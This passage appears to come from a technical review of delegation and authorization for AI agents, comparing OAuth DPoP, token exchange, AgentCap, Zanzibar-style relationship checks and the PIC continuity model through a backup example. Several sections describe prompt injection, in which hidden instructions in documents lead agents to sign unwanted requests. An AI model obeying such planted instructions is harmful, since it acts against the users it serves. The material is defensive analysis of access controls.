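Anyone who copies Carol's macaroon for Y can use it until six o'clock, unless its caveats prevent this. For OAuth tokens, Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify a way to make a copied token useless on its own. The client generates a key pair, and the authorization server, which issues tokens, binds the token to the public key. For every request, the client then signs a new proof with the private key. The proof contains:

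- the method of the request, such as "PUT" for storing a file
- the address of the resource
- the time and a unique identifier
- a hash of the token
- a value chosen by the server, if the server requires one

The receiving server checks that the key in the proof matches the key bound to the token, and that the method, address and hash match the request. These checks stop thieves, as well as a dishonest server that receives the token in an ordinary request and tries to use it elsewhere.

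The server chooses an unpredictable value, which makes it impossible to prepare proofs in advance. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who signs proofs with future dates on a bank computer and copies them to another machine for later use. These proofs are genuine, but using one there doesn't show that the sender has the key.

None of this answers Gallo's objection that the legitimate holder can use the token for an unrelated request. The proofs for Bob's two writes to Y, one for Alice's backup and one for Dave, contain the same method, address and token hash, and would differ only in the time and the identifiers. The proof does not cover the request body, so sending Dave's file instead of Alice's would not change it. It also leaves out the query string, the part of a web address after the question mark. If Carol's service received all copy requests at one address and took the destination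 from the body or the query string, Bob's proof would not cover the choice between Y and Z.

Fett and colleagues left the body out of the proof to keep DPoP simple, and rely on the encrypted connection to protect the body. Their specification lets designers add information to the proof, which could include a task identifier. But Bob would sign the proof, so it would show only that he attributed the write to Alice's backup.

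Key binding also does little against an attacker who can influence the client without stealing its key. According to Fett and colleagues, malicious code running in a web application can create valid proofs while the application is online. AI agents are similarly vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. An agent that follows these instructions signs the request with its own key, so the proof is valid. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that what matters is whether the right principal authorised the particular action, within the intended scope and in the current context, rather than whether the agent holds a credential.

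### Recording earlier agents in a token

Carol cannot use a token bound to Bob's key, so she needs one of her own for the file server. Under OAuth Token Exchange, her service can take the token that arrived with Bob's request and ask the authorization server for a new one. She sends a "subject token", which represents the person she is acting for, and may add an "actor token", which represents her. The new token might contain these fields, in simplified form:

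```
{
  "aud": "file-server",
  "sub": "Alice",
  "scope": "write-Y",
  "act": {
    "sub": "Carol",
    "act": { "sub": "Bob" }
  }
}
```

The token is for use at the file server, and its subject is Alice. The outer "act" claim identifies Carol as the current actor, and the "act" claim nested inside it identifies Bob as an earlier actor. A longer chain would have more nested claims, with the first actor in the innermost one.

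Jones and colleagues specify that a server applying access policy must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors, such as Bob, are "informational only". The file server could have a rule that Carol may not write for Alice, but it must not refuse the token because Bob is in the chain, even if it knows that Bob has misused other customers' files.

The record is also sparse, because an "act" claim covers only the actor's identity. The specification excludes expiry times and audiences because they would have no meaning there. An auditor can learn from the token that Bob took part, but not what Bob was allowed to do or until when.

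The authorization server therefore has to make any check on the chain when it issues a token. A subject token can contain a "may_act" claim, which identifies a party allowed to act for the subject, and the server can use this claim to decide whether to grant the exchange. But the specification leaves the security properties of the tokens and the trust between the parties to each deployment. A new token may have a narrower scope than the old one, but the specification doesn't require this. If the authorization server makes a mistake, the file server cannot detect it from the nested claims.

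An SPKI server enforces the chain by accepting Carol's certificate only if Bob had the permission and the right to delegate it, but the result omits Alice's and Bob's names. Token Exchange keeps the names but does not let the file server use the earlier ones to decide access. After an unwanted write to Y, the OAuth token would help an investigator find out that Bob was involved, whereas the SPKI check could have prevented the write if Bob had no right to delegate to Carol.

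Surapani and colleagues believe that an agent's actions should be traceable to a human, limited to what that human delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements. A record of earlier actors helps people trace an agent's actions and challenge them later, but limiting what an agent can do requires enforcement.

Two drafts, which are not standards, propose ways to make the OAuth record more useful. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that the existing standard has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating a delegation path over several exchanges. They propose six profiles, with options to disclose the full chain, part of it or only the actor. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a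 consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue for authenticated delegation more generally in a position paper, *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*.

### AgentCap: enforcing a chain between AI agents

In *AGENTCAP*, Suresh and Gao (2026) combine signed tokens with a record of every hop. Their system is for AI agents that use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and outside services. They assume that an attacker may control documents, tool results or messages between agents, and that the model may do what the attacker wants. They also assume that every tool call passes through their checks (complete mediation).

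When an agent proposes a tool call, it also has to declare an intent, such as "pay_bill". A policy engine outside the model issues a token only if seven conditions hold:

1. The system has not isolated the agent for suspicious behaviour.
2. The requested capability is in the system's catalogue.
3. Sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, have an acceptable source.
4. The policy allows the declared intent for this capability.
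5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent has any other capabilities that the policy requires first.
7. The new capability would not create a forbidden combination with those already held in the session.

The token covers one action on one resource, and it has an expiry time and a budget of allowed calls. It is also tied to one agent, one session and one declared intent. A separate gateway checks the token again before passing the call to the tool.

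Suppose Bob and Carol are both agents in such a system, and Bob has a token for (write, Y). He can create a child token for Carol if it satisfies these conditions, with the parent's values on the right:

- action′ = action
- resource′ = resource
- budget′ ≤ budget
- expiry′ ≤ expiry
- depth′ < depth

Depth, the number of further delegations allowed, falls at every hop, so the chain must eventually end. AgentCap brings back the numerical limit that the SPKI group rejected. In the sample policy, the maximum is three, and a rule allows supervisors to delegate to workers. The old objection about width also applies, because these conditions compare each child only with its parent. On their own, they would let Bob use a budget of five to give two workers five each.

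Bob signs every field of the child token except the signature. When Carol uses the token, the gateway works back from it, the leaf, to the root, the token that the policy engine issued. At each hop, the gateway checks the delegator's signature, compares the child's limits with a copy of the parent's limits from the time of delegation, and checks that nobody has revoked the token. Finally, it checks the policy engine's signature on the root. All of these checks must succeed for each request, and the gateway never reuses earlier results.

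If Bob tries to give Carol more authority than he has, the gateway rejects the chain instead of trimming it as SPKI does. The chain still identifies each delegator, unlike an SPKI result, and its links affect the decision, unlike the nested claims in OAuth. AgentCap can also reduce an agent's authority after issuing a token. By default, an agent loses write access after two consecutive anomalies, such as denied requests, and the system isolates it after three.

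### How well does AgentCap work?

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of prompt-injection attacks. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked versions in banking, travel, Slack and workspace settings. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases, and they added 51 clean ones. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on the same tasks with and without AgentCap. They wrote the policies from the descriptions of the tools and user tasks and did not change them after seeing results.

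| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without → with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without → with | Loss on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 65.37% | 5.9 points |

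On AgentDojo, AgentCap completed 78.35% of clean tasks and 74.88% of attacked ones, compared with 68.04% and 59.64% for Progent, a system in which the model generates its own policy for each task. Progent often blocked legitimate calls because its policies allowed only the arguments the model had predicted.

The fall in successful attacks is large, but each figure comes from a single run, and the clean InjecAgent set is so small that 5.9 points is about three tasks. The policies may also be better than most organisations could write, since Suresh and Gao knew what the users in the benchmarks would ask for. Some attacks that still worked against GPT-4o exploited arguments the policy did not protect or fields it did not mark as untrusted. An attacker who knew the policy could look for such gaps.

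These benchmark results mainly support checking tool calls outside the model. The evidence on delegation comes from smaller scenarios that Suresh and Gao built themselves. In two of these, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. In another, they compared it with tokens limited only by lifetime and number of calls. Those tokens let eight calls through before reaching the call limit, whereas AgentCap completed the intended work and blocked all three malicious calls. The checks took a median of 151.4 microseconds for a three-level chain, so speed is unlikely to be a reason for leaving them out.

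AgentCap still relies on the policy to block a copy to Z that Alice requests herself. If an attacker hid "copy X to Z" in a document, AgentCap could reject the destination because it came only from untrusted content. But if Alice asked for a backup to Z, the destination would pass this check because the system trusts the user's instruction. Carol could then obtain a token for Z if the policy allowed her to write there for backups. To prevent this, whoever writes the policy would have to anticipate that Carol is allowed to write to Z but Alice is not allowed to make her do so.

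AgentCap also doesn't yet cover the case where Bob and Carol belong to separate companies. Its chains end at one policy engine's key and stay within one session. Suresh and Gao leave delegation between independently run agents and servers to future work.

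## What changes if delegation is a record checked at each use?

A signed token carries the terms of a delegation to the server that enforces them. The system can instead keep those terms in its own records and look them up for each request. Carol then only has to prove who she is, and the server checks the records to see whether Alice has delegated to Bob and Bob to Carol. If Alice deletes her entry at 9:05, a lookup at 9:10 fails, and nobody has to recover a token from Bob.

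### When does one principal speak for another?

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) gives a logic for deciding when one principal's request counts as another's. "A speaks for B", written A ⇒ B, means that if A says something, B says it too. B can give A this power by saying that A speaks for B.

Alice doesn't want Bob to speak for her about everything. The logic therefore lets her act in a role, "Alice as Backup", which is a separate principal with less authority than Alice. Call it R. She adds R to the access lists, so that R may read X and write to Y. The file server can then decide whether to let Carol write to Y:

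1. Alice, acting as R, says that Bob speaks for R. By the handover rule, Bob ⇒ R.
2. Bob says that Carol speaks for R. Since Bob ⇒ R, R says this too, and the handover rule gives Carol ⇒ R.
3. Carol says "write to Y". Since Carol ⇒ R, R says this too.
4. The list for Y allows R to write, so the server allows the write.

The derivation is the same whether the server learns what Alice and Bob said from signed certificates or from a database.

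Carol gains permissions by speaking for R and keeps her own. If she says "write to Z", the server finds her name on Z's list and allows the write, even if Alice asked for it. Lampson and colleagues address this with a compound principal, "Carol for Alice", which requires Alice to delegate and Carol to accept. Z's list contains Carol but not "Carol for Alice", so a request in the compound name fails. Carol's program still has to use that name, just as Hardy's compiler needed a way to choose between its two sources of authority.

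### Does the delegator keep the right?

Alice can still write to Y after she delegates that privilege to Bob. *Delegation in Role-Based Access Control* (Crampton and Khambhammettu, 2006) calls this grant delegation. In transfer delegation, the delegator gives the right to the delegate and can no longer use it. The paper observes that earlier work on systems that assign permissions to roles, such as "manager", had mostly ignored transfers because they are harder to enforce. For instance, if managers automatically have every permission that employees have, a manager who transfers the employee role may keep its permissions through the manager role.

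Alice might want a transfer so that she can't change Y while the backup is running. A system with records can suspend her entry while Bob's is active and restore it afterwards. A signed token can't do this alone, because Alice can keep a copy of the token she sends to Bob. The server would also have to keep a record that she had given up her right.

### Following relations to an answer

Large organisations usually give access to groups and folders rather than listing every person who may use each file, so access changes as people join groups and move files. Relationship-based access control records who belongs to each group and which folder holds each file, and works out permissions from these facts. The best-known example is Zanzibar (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019), which handles permissions for Google Drive, YouTube and other Google services.

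Each fact is a tuple of an object, a relation and a subject. Suppose that the store contains these three:

```
(Y, parent, folder F)
(folder F, writer, members of Operations)
(Operations, member, Alice)
```

Under one rule, anyone who may write to a folder may also write to the files in it. When Alice asks to write to file Y, the system finds no direct entry for her, so it follows the file's "parent" relation to folder F, then the folder's "writer" relation to the Operations group, where it finds her listed as a member. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) write this question as Check(u, ℓ, o), which is true if user u is in the set of users who have relation ℓ to object o. A rule can combine such sets by union, intersection or difference, so it could allow all of a folder's writers except those on a list of suspended accounts.

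### What if the record is out of date?

Google keeps copies of the tuples in data centres around the world, and a copy may lag behind the latest change. Pang and colleagues describe two errors that can result, which they call the "new enemy" problem. In the first, Alice removes Bob from a folder and then asks Carol to put new files there. Bob may be able to read the new files if a check ignores the order of these changes. In the second, Alice removes Bob from a document before Carol adds new text to it, but Bob sees the text because a check uses the old access list.

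Zanzibar prevents both errors without having to read the latest data for every check. When Carol wants to change a document, the application checks her permission with Zanzibar, which uses the latest tuples. Zanzibar returns the result with a token, called a "zookie", that encodes the time of the check, and the application stores the zookie with the new version of the document. When somebody later asks to read that version, the application sends the zookie back, and Zanzibar must use tuples at least as recent as the time it encodes. A nearby copy of the data is usually recent enough.

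Bob may therefore be able to read an old version for a short time after Alice removes him. This does little harm, since he could have read it before. An outdated permission check is more serious for a write, because Bob could do new damage, which is a good reason to check writes against the latest tuples. Many actions of AI agents, such as making a payment or deleting a file, can also do new damage, so a system that controls agents through stored delegations should probably check them against the latest record too, even if that takes longer.

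### Adding agents to existing permissions

Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, add agents to systems of this kind without changing the rules for people. They distinguish six types of delegation:

- Full delegation lets the agent do whatever the delegator can, as in an unrestricted "speaks for".
- Scoped delegation covers only some actions or resources.
- Conditional delegation works only in certain circumstances, such as inside the company's network.
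- Depth-bounded delegation limits how many times agents can pass the authority on. With a bound K of 0, Bob cannot involve Carol at all, and with K = 1 he can, but she cannot involve anyone else.
- Temporal delegation has a start or end time.
- Group delegation requires several people to approve, such as two out of three managers.

The core design supports conditions and time limits directly. The depth bound is an optional extra that needs a separate relation for each level, so it suits only small values of K. For group delegation, another trusted component must confirm the approvals before the system stores the delegation.

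The design also records where each agent is working. A session represents a running agent, and it belongs to a scope, such as a project or department. Scopes form a tree, as do the folders they cover. If Carol has a session in a department's scope, it also counts for the projects below, and a folder's permissions extend to the folders inside it. Administrators can therefore limit an agent to part of the organisation without listing every file. For Carol's write to Y, the relevant tuples might be:

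| Object | Relation | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| folder F, which contains Y | writer | Alice |
| Alice | delegatee | Bob, until 18:00 |
| Bob | delegatee | Carol |
| session 17 | actor | Carol |
| scope "backups" | holder | session 17 |
| folder F | in_scope | scope "backups" |

The system computes two sets of agents. One contains agents with an active session in the folder's scope or a scope above it. The other contains agents linked by an unbroken chain of delegations to a person who may write to the folder. Carol is in both sets, so the system allows the write. At six o'clock, Alice's delegation to Bob expires and breaks the chain. Carol then loses access too, even though nobody has changed her entry.

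Ibrahim and Li prove that whenever their system grants an agent access, some person has the required permission, a valid chain leads from that person to the agent, and the agent has a session in a suitable scope. They also prove that adding agents does not change people's own permissions. The design therefore implements grant delegation, although the legal definition that inspired it describes a transfer of duties.

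### How much do these checks slow the system down?

Ibrahim and Li tested their design in OpenFGA, an open-source system modelled on Zanzibar, with artificial data for Google Drive and Slack. They ran 1,000 operations for each of 13 sizes of organisation, on a single machine with 16 GB of memory. The smallest and largest cases show the range:

| Test | Tuples, with agents | Median check, without → with agents | Mean check time, with ÷ without | Median write |
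|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive, 20 users and 8 agents | 150 | 2.0 → 2.2 ms | 1.10 | 5.2 ms |
| Drive, 1,000 users and 500 agents | 786,300 | 5.3 → 6.8 ms | 2.20 | 9.4 ms |
| Slack, 50 users and 5 agents | 120 | 2.0 → 2.0 ms | 1.01 | 4.5 ms |
| Slack, 1,200 users and 300 agents | 386,700 | 3.7 → 4.5 ms | 2.16 | 5.2 ms |

In the largest cases, the median check time rose by less than a third but the mean more than doubled, so a minority of checks must have become much slower. Longer chains, competition with writes, or both may have slowed them. The test without agents ran only checks, while a fifth of the operations in the test with agents were writes that added new delegations and sessions.

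Ibrahim and Li expect that caching would make checks faster, but a cache can return outdated relations, bringing back the problem that Zanzibar's zookies solve. Their tests measured speed and memory but did not include attacks.

### Whose delegation is it?

In this design agents have no permissions of their own, so Carol's standing right to write to Z disappears. This solves the problem of Alice's request for a copy to Z if nobody has delegated that right to Carol. But suppose Dave may write to Z and uses Carol's service, which has a session covering Z's folder. When Alice asks for the copy, the system finds a person who may write to Z, a delegation chain from him to Carol, and a suitable session. It allows the write, although Dave had no part in the request.

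The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that someone's delegation covers the access. Ibrahim and Li describe a session as an agent acting under a specific delegation, yet their schema links a session only to the agent and the scope. The check determines whether Carol may write, but not for whom. One solution is to give Carol's service a separate identity for each customer, much like "Carol for Alice" in the 1992 logic, but then the service has to use the right one.

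The schema also uses a single "delegatee" relation for all permissions. If Alice may both read and write in folder F, Bob and Carol get both rights unless the designer adds a condition to separate reading from writing. The backup example would need such a condition, because Alice wants to delegate (write, Y) without (read, Y).

Ibrahim and Li give an example in which these limits matter. Alice's planning agent delegates document reading to one agent and code changes to another. A design document contains a hidden instruction to push the repository's contents to production. The reading agent may treat the instruction as legitimate, but the system refuses the push because that agent has no delegation for the repository. The check would not stop a hidden instruction to do something within the agent's delegation, such as reading a different document in the same folder.

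Surapani and colleagues explain this limit by distinguishing the delegation graph, which shows who passed authority to whom, from the provenance graph, which shows where the content that led to an action came from. They argue that a system should consult both at each tool call, because the first shows what authority is available and the second shows whether that content may trigger its use. Delegation records supply only the first graph.

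### A delegation record for each subagent

*Delegation as Data* (Windley, 2026) describes a demonstration that ties each delegation to a session. It uses OpenClaw, an AI agent, and Cedar, a language for writing access policies. The main agent can start subagents to do parts of its work. Subagents are a separate type of principal, so a policy that gives permissions to main agents does not automatically apply to them. Everything runs in one organisation under one set of policies, so the demonstration fits the backup example only if Carol is a subagent that Bob starts in his own system.

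Before starting Carol, Bob creates a record of what she may do. It can list permitted actions, restrict file paths or commands, and set an expiry time. An enforcement point then intercepts each action Carol attempts:

1. It looks up the delegation record for her session.
2. It checks that the record has not expired.
3. It checks that the record includes the action.
4. It adds the terms of the delegation to the request.
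5. It sends the request to the policy engine and identifies Carol as a subagent.

The policy engine decides whether the written policies allow the request under those terms. If Carol tries to write to Z, the engine denies the request because the record does not cover that path, regardless of her instructions. The enforcement point has to check the time itself because Cedar does not read a clock.

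When Bob delegates to a new subagent, the policies stay the same and only the data changes. Windley thinks this makes the system easier to reason about and harder to attack. The designer still has to choose the record's format carefully, because a record that listed the actions "read, write" and the paths "X, Y" separately would also allow Carol to write to X and read Y, permissions that Alice withheld from Bob.

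The demonstration also lets Bob decide what to delegate, usually guided by his prompt. Windley says that Bob cannot delegate authority he lacks, but that nothing else limits his choice. An attacker who misleads Bob could therefore get him to create a record that grants too much authority, and the system would enforce it. Windley acknowledges this simplification and suggests that some organisations may require human approval. The five steps also include no check that Bob still has the authority he passed on, so if Alice later reduced Bob's authority, somebody would have to make sure that Carol's record changed too.

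### Returning to the identity provider at each hop

When Bob and Carol work for separate companies, they may not share a policy engine but may trust the same identity provider, the service where Alice signs in. *Identity Assertion Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2025) defines a grant that an application can obtain from the identity provider and exchange for an access token at another company. Bob can use this grant to call Carol's service because he has evidence that Alice signed in.

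Carol's service is in a harder position. It has only the token that Bob sent, which the file server doesn't accept. It may not even know who Alice is at the file server, because each company can know her by a different identifier that only the identity provider can match. McGuinness and Parecki (2026), in *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose a way to continue the chain by returning to the identity provider:

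1. Bob exchanges Alice's sign-in token at the identity provider for a grant addressed to Carol's authorization server. The identity provider records who Alice and Bob are, how she signed in, and any limits on who may continue the chain and what they may obtain. It puts a random reference to this first hop, H0, in the grant.
2. Bob exchanges the grant for an access token at Carol's authorization server, which links H0 to that authorization.
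3. Bob calls Carol's service with the access token.
4. Carol's service exchanges that token at its own authorization server for an Identity Continuation Assertion. This is a signed statement that the server accepted H0, that the authorization is still active, and that Carol's service is the one continuing it. It works only with the service's key and should last no longer than 300 seconds.
5. Carol's service presents the assertion to the identity provider, proves that it has the key, and asks for access to the file server. If the identity provider agrees, it records a second hop, H1, as a child of H0 and issues a new grant.
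6. Carol's service exchanges this grant for an access token at the file server's authorization server and writes to Y.

The assertion doesn't identify Alice or name the file server, and it doesn't grant any right to use the server. An earlier design relied more on the assertion, which McGuinness described in June 2026 as carrying "verifiable evidence of a delegation chain". By August, McGuinness had moved the chain into the identity provider's records and left only a reference to it in the assertion.

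At step 5, the identity provider makes a new decision. It checks that nobody has revoked this hop or an earlier one, and that both the original authorization and current policy allow the access Carol's service requests. Current policy can narrow the original authorization but cannot expand it. In one of McGuinness and Parecki's examples, Alice authorizes a daily summary of her calendar, and the agent later asks to read her mail. The company's policy allows agents to read mail, but Alice's authorization covers only the calendar, so the identity provider refuses.

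An authorization can also be broader, such as read access to whatever the company currently classes as a productivity service. When the company adds a wiki to that class, existing chains can reach it without new approval from Alice. The permissions on Bob's first token apply only to Carol's service, so they don't limit which other services the chain can reach. If that token is a bearer token, a thief could use it to make Carol's service request anything the original authorization allows.

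The new access token identifies Alice as the user, so the file server can apply her permissions and refuse a write to Z. This works only if Carol's service uses that token instead of its own right to write there, and matches each token to the correct customer. If requests from Alice and Dave arrive together, Carol's service could present Alice's token while working for Dave. The draft prevents the service from attaching a different chain to a token, but lets it choose which token to present. McGuinness and Parecki also let each organisation decide whether an action serves the task that the user authorised.

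The identity provider decides whether to allow each new hop, but not each write. Carol's service can reuse its access token until it expires, even if Alice ends the chain before then. In one of the draft's examples, grants last five minutes and the gateway's access token lasts ten. With the same lifetimes at the file server, a grant issued just before Alice withdrew at 9:05 could allow writes until almost 9:20, so the write at 9:10 would go ahead.

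Because the identity provider's central record covers every branch, the provider can limit how widely a chain spreads, which is hard to do with SPKI or AgentCap. The draft requires it to set a maximum number of hops for the whole chain. The provider may also limit how many hops can branch from one point and how quickly a chain can grow.

The proposal is at an early stage. The September version, number 02, is an individual draft that expires on 13 March 2027. It is not a standard, and no working group has adopted it. However, the OAuth working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has adopted the grant that the proposal builds on.

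### The price of a central record

When delegation is a record, somebody has to be able to reach the authority that keeps it, which a simple macaroon or certificate chain doesn't require. If the identity provider is unavailable, Carol's service cannot continue the chain and the backup may fail. A partial failure can have the same effect, because the identity provider must accept each assertion only once. To do that, it needs a shared list of the assertions it has seen, and any of its servers that can't reach the list has to refuse requests.

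Pang and colleagues reported that Google's central service, Zanzibar, was available more than 99.999% of the time over three years, but few organisations can build such a service. Lampson and colleagues suggested a compromise for certificates, in which an offline authority signs a long-lived certificate and an online service confirms it for short periods. An attacker who takes over the online service can keep existing certificates valid but cannot issue new ones. McGuinness similarly recommends narrowing tokens offline when the user's identity and the trusted issuer stay the same, and returning to the identity provider when either changes or when each company must recheck current policy. A deployment can do both. For instance, Carol could pass narrower tokens between her own programs and contact the identity provider only to reach the file server.

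The delay is probably a smaller problem. Zanzibar answered 95% of requests within 10 milliseconds, and Ibrahim and Li's median checks took less than seven. Agents often take seconds to choose their next step, so a few milliseconds would hardly matter. The Identity Continuation Assertion adds more delay, though the draft gives no measurements. Carol's first call to the file server requires three exchanges with authorization servers, possibly in different companies, but her later calls need none until the token expires.

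A central record also gives its keeper a lot of information. In Ibrahim and Li's system, an auditor can look up in one place which agents currently have access to somebody's health records. This is useful for finding mistakes, but anyone who gains access to the store can look up the same thing. In McGuinness and Parecki's design, the companies can know Alice by different identifiers, which makes it harder for them to combine their data about her. But the identity provider can link all of these identifiers, and it learns which companies took part in her request and in what order.

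The new grant lists earlier agents, so it may also show the file server that Bob was involved. The identity provider can shorten the list to protect their privacy, but the file server then cannot rely on the list to refuse every chain that included Bob. Alice, Bob and Carol work in separate companies, so they may first struggle to agree on an identity provider. Bob would have to reveal to the provider which suppliers he uses for which customers, and if the file server didn't trust the same provider, the companies would need a separate agreement to reach the server.

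## How does the proof-of-continuity model work?

Delegation records can show that Alice still authorises Bob and Carol, but not which request a particular write belongs to. Gallo's Provenance Identity Continuity (PIC) model makes the link between a write and its request part of the authorisation decision. Alice's request starts a lineage with a fixed set of privileges. A later step may use a privilege only if an unbroken chain connects the step to her request and the privilege has stayed in the set throughout.

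Gallo published an early draft, *PIC Model*, in December 2025, but it is now obsolete. The current specification and reference code come from Nitro Agility, a company he co-founded. According to *Authority is Not a Token* (Gallo and Silvestri, 2026), he also co-chairs a working group on AI agents at the Decentralized Identity Foundation. The theory is in two preprints he wrote alone, dated 8 July and 25 September 2026. Neither mentions review by a journal or conference. In the July preprint, Gallo thanks Karp for stress-testing the ideas but adds that this does not imply Karp's endorsement.

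Gallo's claims have become more modest. The early draft presented continuity as a replacement for proof of possession, and so did *Provenance Identity Continuity (PIC)*, an April talk by two of the company's co-founders (Gallo and Radesca, 2026). Since July, Gallo has described continuity and proof of possession as complementary.

### From a request to a chain

The model has five basic definitions:

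1. The origin context, C₀, is the set of privileges that a requester selects for one request from those she has. Alice has four privileges over X and Y, and for her backup she selects C₀ = {(read, X), (write, Y)}.
2. A step, sᵢ, is one piece of work in the chain, such as Bob's handling of Alice's request. An executor, which may be a service, an agent or any other program, carries out the step. Each step has an authority context Cᵢ.
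3. Proof of relationship, PoR(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁), holds if sᵢ₊₁ is a valid causal continuation of sᵢ in the same lineage. It covers a single hop.
4. A transition from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁ is valid if PoR(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds and Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ, so that the new context contains nothing the old one lacked.
5. Proof of continuity, PoC, holds for a chain if every transition in it is valid.

A step may use a privilege only if the privilege is in the context of that step and of every earlier one. Since contexts never grow, a verifier needs to check only the latest context once the chain is known to be valid. If one step drops a privilege, no later step in the lineage can use it. For example, if Bob passed on only (write, Y), Carol's service could not get (read, X) back from anyone further along.

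The distinction between steps and executors matters because one executor can carry out many steps. Bob's jobs for Alice and Dave are different steps in different lineages, each with its own context.

The word "identity" in the model's name refers to the principal at the origin, in this case Alice. The system needs her identity there to establish which privileges she may select. Each later step needs only a context and a connection to the previous step. It doesn't have to carry Alice's identity, though that may still be useful for logs and investigations.

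Gallo assumes that executors may be faulty or misled and that an attacker may control the contents of requests. The attacker cannot forge the evidence that one step continues another, or get the verifier to accept a context that has grown.

### Why Carol's right to Z stays out

The main safety result, origin-bounded authority, takes two lines to prove:

- Every valid transition satisfies Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ, so Cₙ ⊆ Cₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ C₀.
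- A privilege that is missing from C₀ is therefore missing from every later context.

The proof is short because the definition of a valid transition already rules out growth in authority. It is harder to establish that each step in a real system continues the one before.

Alice's ordinary backup to Y has three steps:

| Step | Executor | Authority context | Other privileges the executor's owner has |
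|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | Alice's program | (read, X), (write, Y) | (write, X), (read, Y) |
| s₁ | Bob's agent | (read, X), (write, Y) | none relevant |
| s₂ | Carol's service | (read, X), (write, Y) | (write, Z) |

Carol's service may write to Y because (write, Y) is in C₂. If Alice instead asks for the copy to go to Z, her C₀ cannot include (write, Z), because she can select only privileges she has and she lacks that one. Carol has it, but the model has no rule for adding an executor's own privileges to the context. If her service added it anyway, C₂ would contain a privilege that C₁ lacked, so the transition would be invalid and the verifier would refuse the write.

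Carol keeps her right to write to Z and can use it for a customer whose own request includes that privilege. The result covers only writes that the system treats as part of Alice's lineage. Ruling out confused deputies altogether requires further assumptions about how the system guards Z and how it attributes Carol's writes to requests.

Contexts also separate tasks for the same user. Gallo and Radesca describe an online service that regularly backs up all of Alice's files. She later asks it to summarise one low-risk document and send the summary to a collaborator. The service uses the backup token by mistake, reads all her documents and sends out a summary of everything. Nobody has exceeded Alice's permissions, and every action uses the same identity. In the PIC model, the summary task has its own lineage, and its context includes only the one document. The service may still have the right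 to read the others for backups, but it can't use that right in this lineage.

The same limit applies to an AI agent that follows hidden instructions. If Alice's request authorises only (summarise, d), where d is a document, then hidden instructions in d to delete files cannot lead to a valid deletion. But they could still make the agent write a misleading summary, because the context allows it to summarise d.

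### Authority to cause

Gallo defines C₀ as what the requester is entitled to cause, whoever performs it. Delegation can therefore include actions the requester can't perform directly, even though contexts never grow. For example, a customer paying in an online shop can't move money between banks herself, but she is entitled to cause the payment, so the payment service's transfer is a valid continuation of her request.

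An act that realises nothing in C₀ counts as the deputy's own and belongs to a lineage that starts with the deputy. Gallo puts the Tymshare compiler's write to its statistics file in this category. The compiler originates that write, so the user's context is irrelevant to it. Overwriting BILL was different because the user chose the target.

Services may also describe the same job in different terms. Suppose Bob offers one operation, (back up, X), while the file server supports only reading and writing. The model then needs a policy translation, T, to convert a context at one hop into the terms of the next. T might convert (back up, X) into (read, X) and (write, Y). The condition on authority becomes Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ T(Cᵢ).

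Gallo takes these translations as given and leaves how to write and check them to future work. If the translation let a backup go to any file that Carol's service can reach, Alice could overwrite Z and every transition would still be valid. He classes this as an error in the policy, not a breach of the model. That is reasonable, but somebody still has to decide what each caller should be allowed to make happen. The two-line proof also requires that removing a privilege from a context never adds anything to its translation. Gallo doesn't state this condition, though he may consider it part of what makes a translation sound.

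### When the next executor doesn't exist yet

In the queue example, Bob finishes his part soon after 9:00 and Carol's service starts the copy at 9:10. A cloud platform might start the program that makes the copy at 9:09, with a new key. In that case, Bob could not have tied a token to that key or named the program as the recipient, because neither existed when he finished. Message queues make this harder still, because the sender may not know whether one program, several or none will take the message.

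The new program could ask an authorization server for its own token. Gallo objects that this token would be based on fresh evidence of what the program is. Unless the token also records which request it continues, the program could just as easily use it for someone else's request.

In the PIC model, Bob's step produces a continuation, which contains an authority context and refers to his step. When a program picks up the continuation, the system checks the context and the relationship to Bob's step. A bearer token would also work for a program that didn't exist when Bob sent it, but it would work for a thief too. The continuation can limit this risk by naming the company or verifier that should receive it, without having to name the program.

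### Limiting who may continue the task

An authority context limits what Carol's service may do, but not which programs may take part. Gallo and Radesca mention a backup that has to run in the EU, and a set of privileges over X and Y can't express that requirement. Gallo therefore adds conditions on the executors in the September paper.

A designer first chooses the characteristics that matter, such as an executor's organisation, its role and the principal it acts for. Each characteristic divides the executors into classes, with those that match on it in the same class. An executor's profile, written q(x), lists its class for each characteristic. If a cloud platform runs two identical copies of Carol's program for the same customer, they have the same profile, and a rule based on profiles has to treat them alike.

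A hop involves two executors, so the model describes it by the pair of their profiles, τᵢ = (q(xᵢ), q(xᵢ₊₁)). Each step also has a relational envelope, ρᵢ, which is a condition that the next pair must satisfy. A transition is now valid only if it meets four conditions:

1. PoR(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁): the new step continues the old one.
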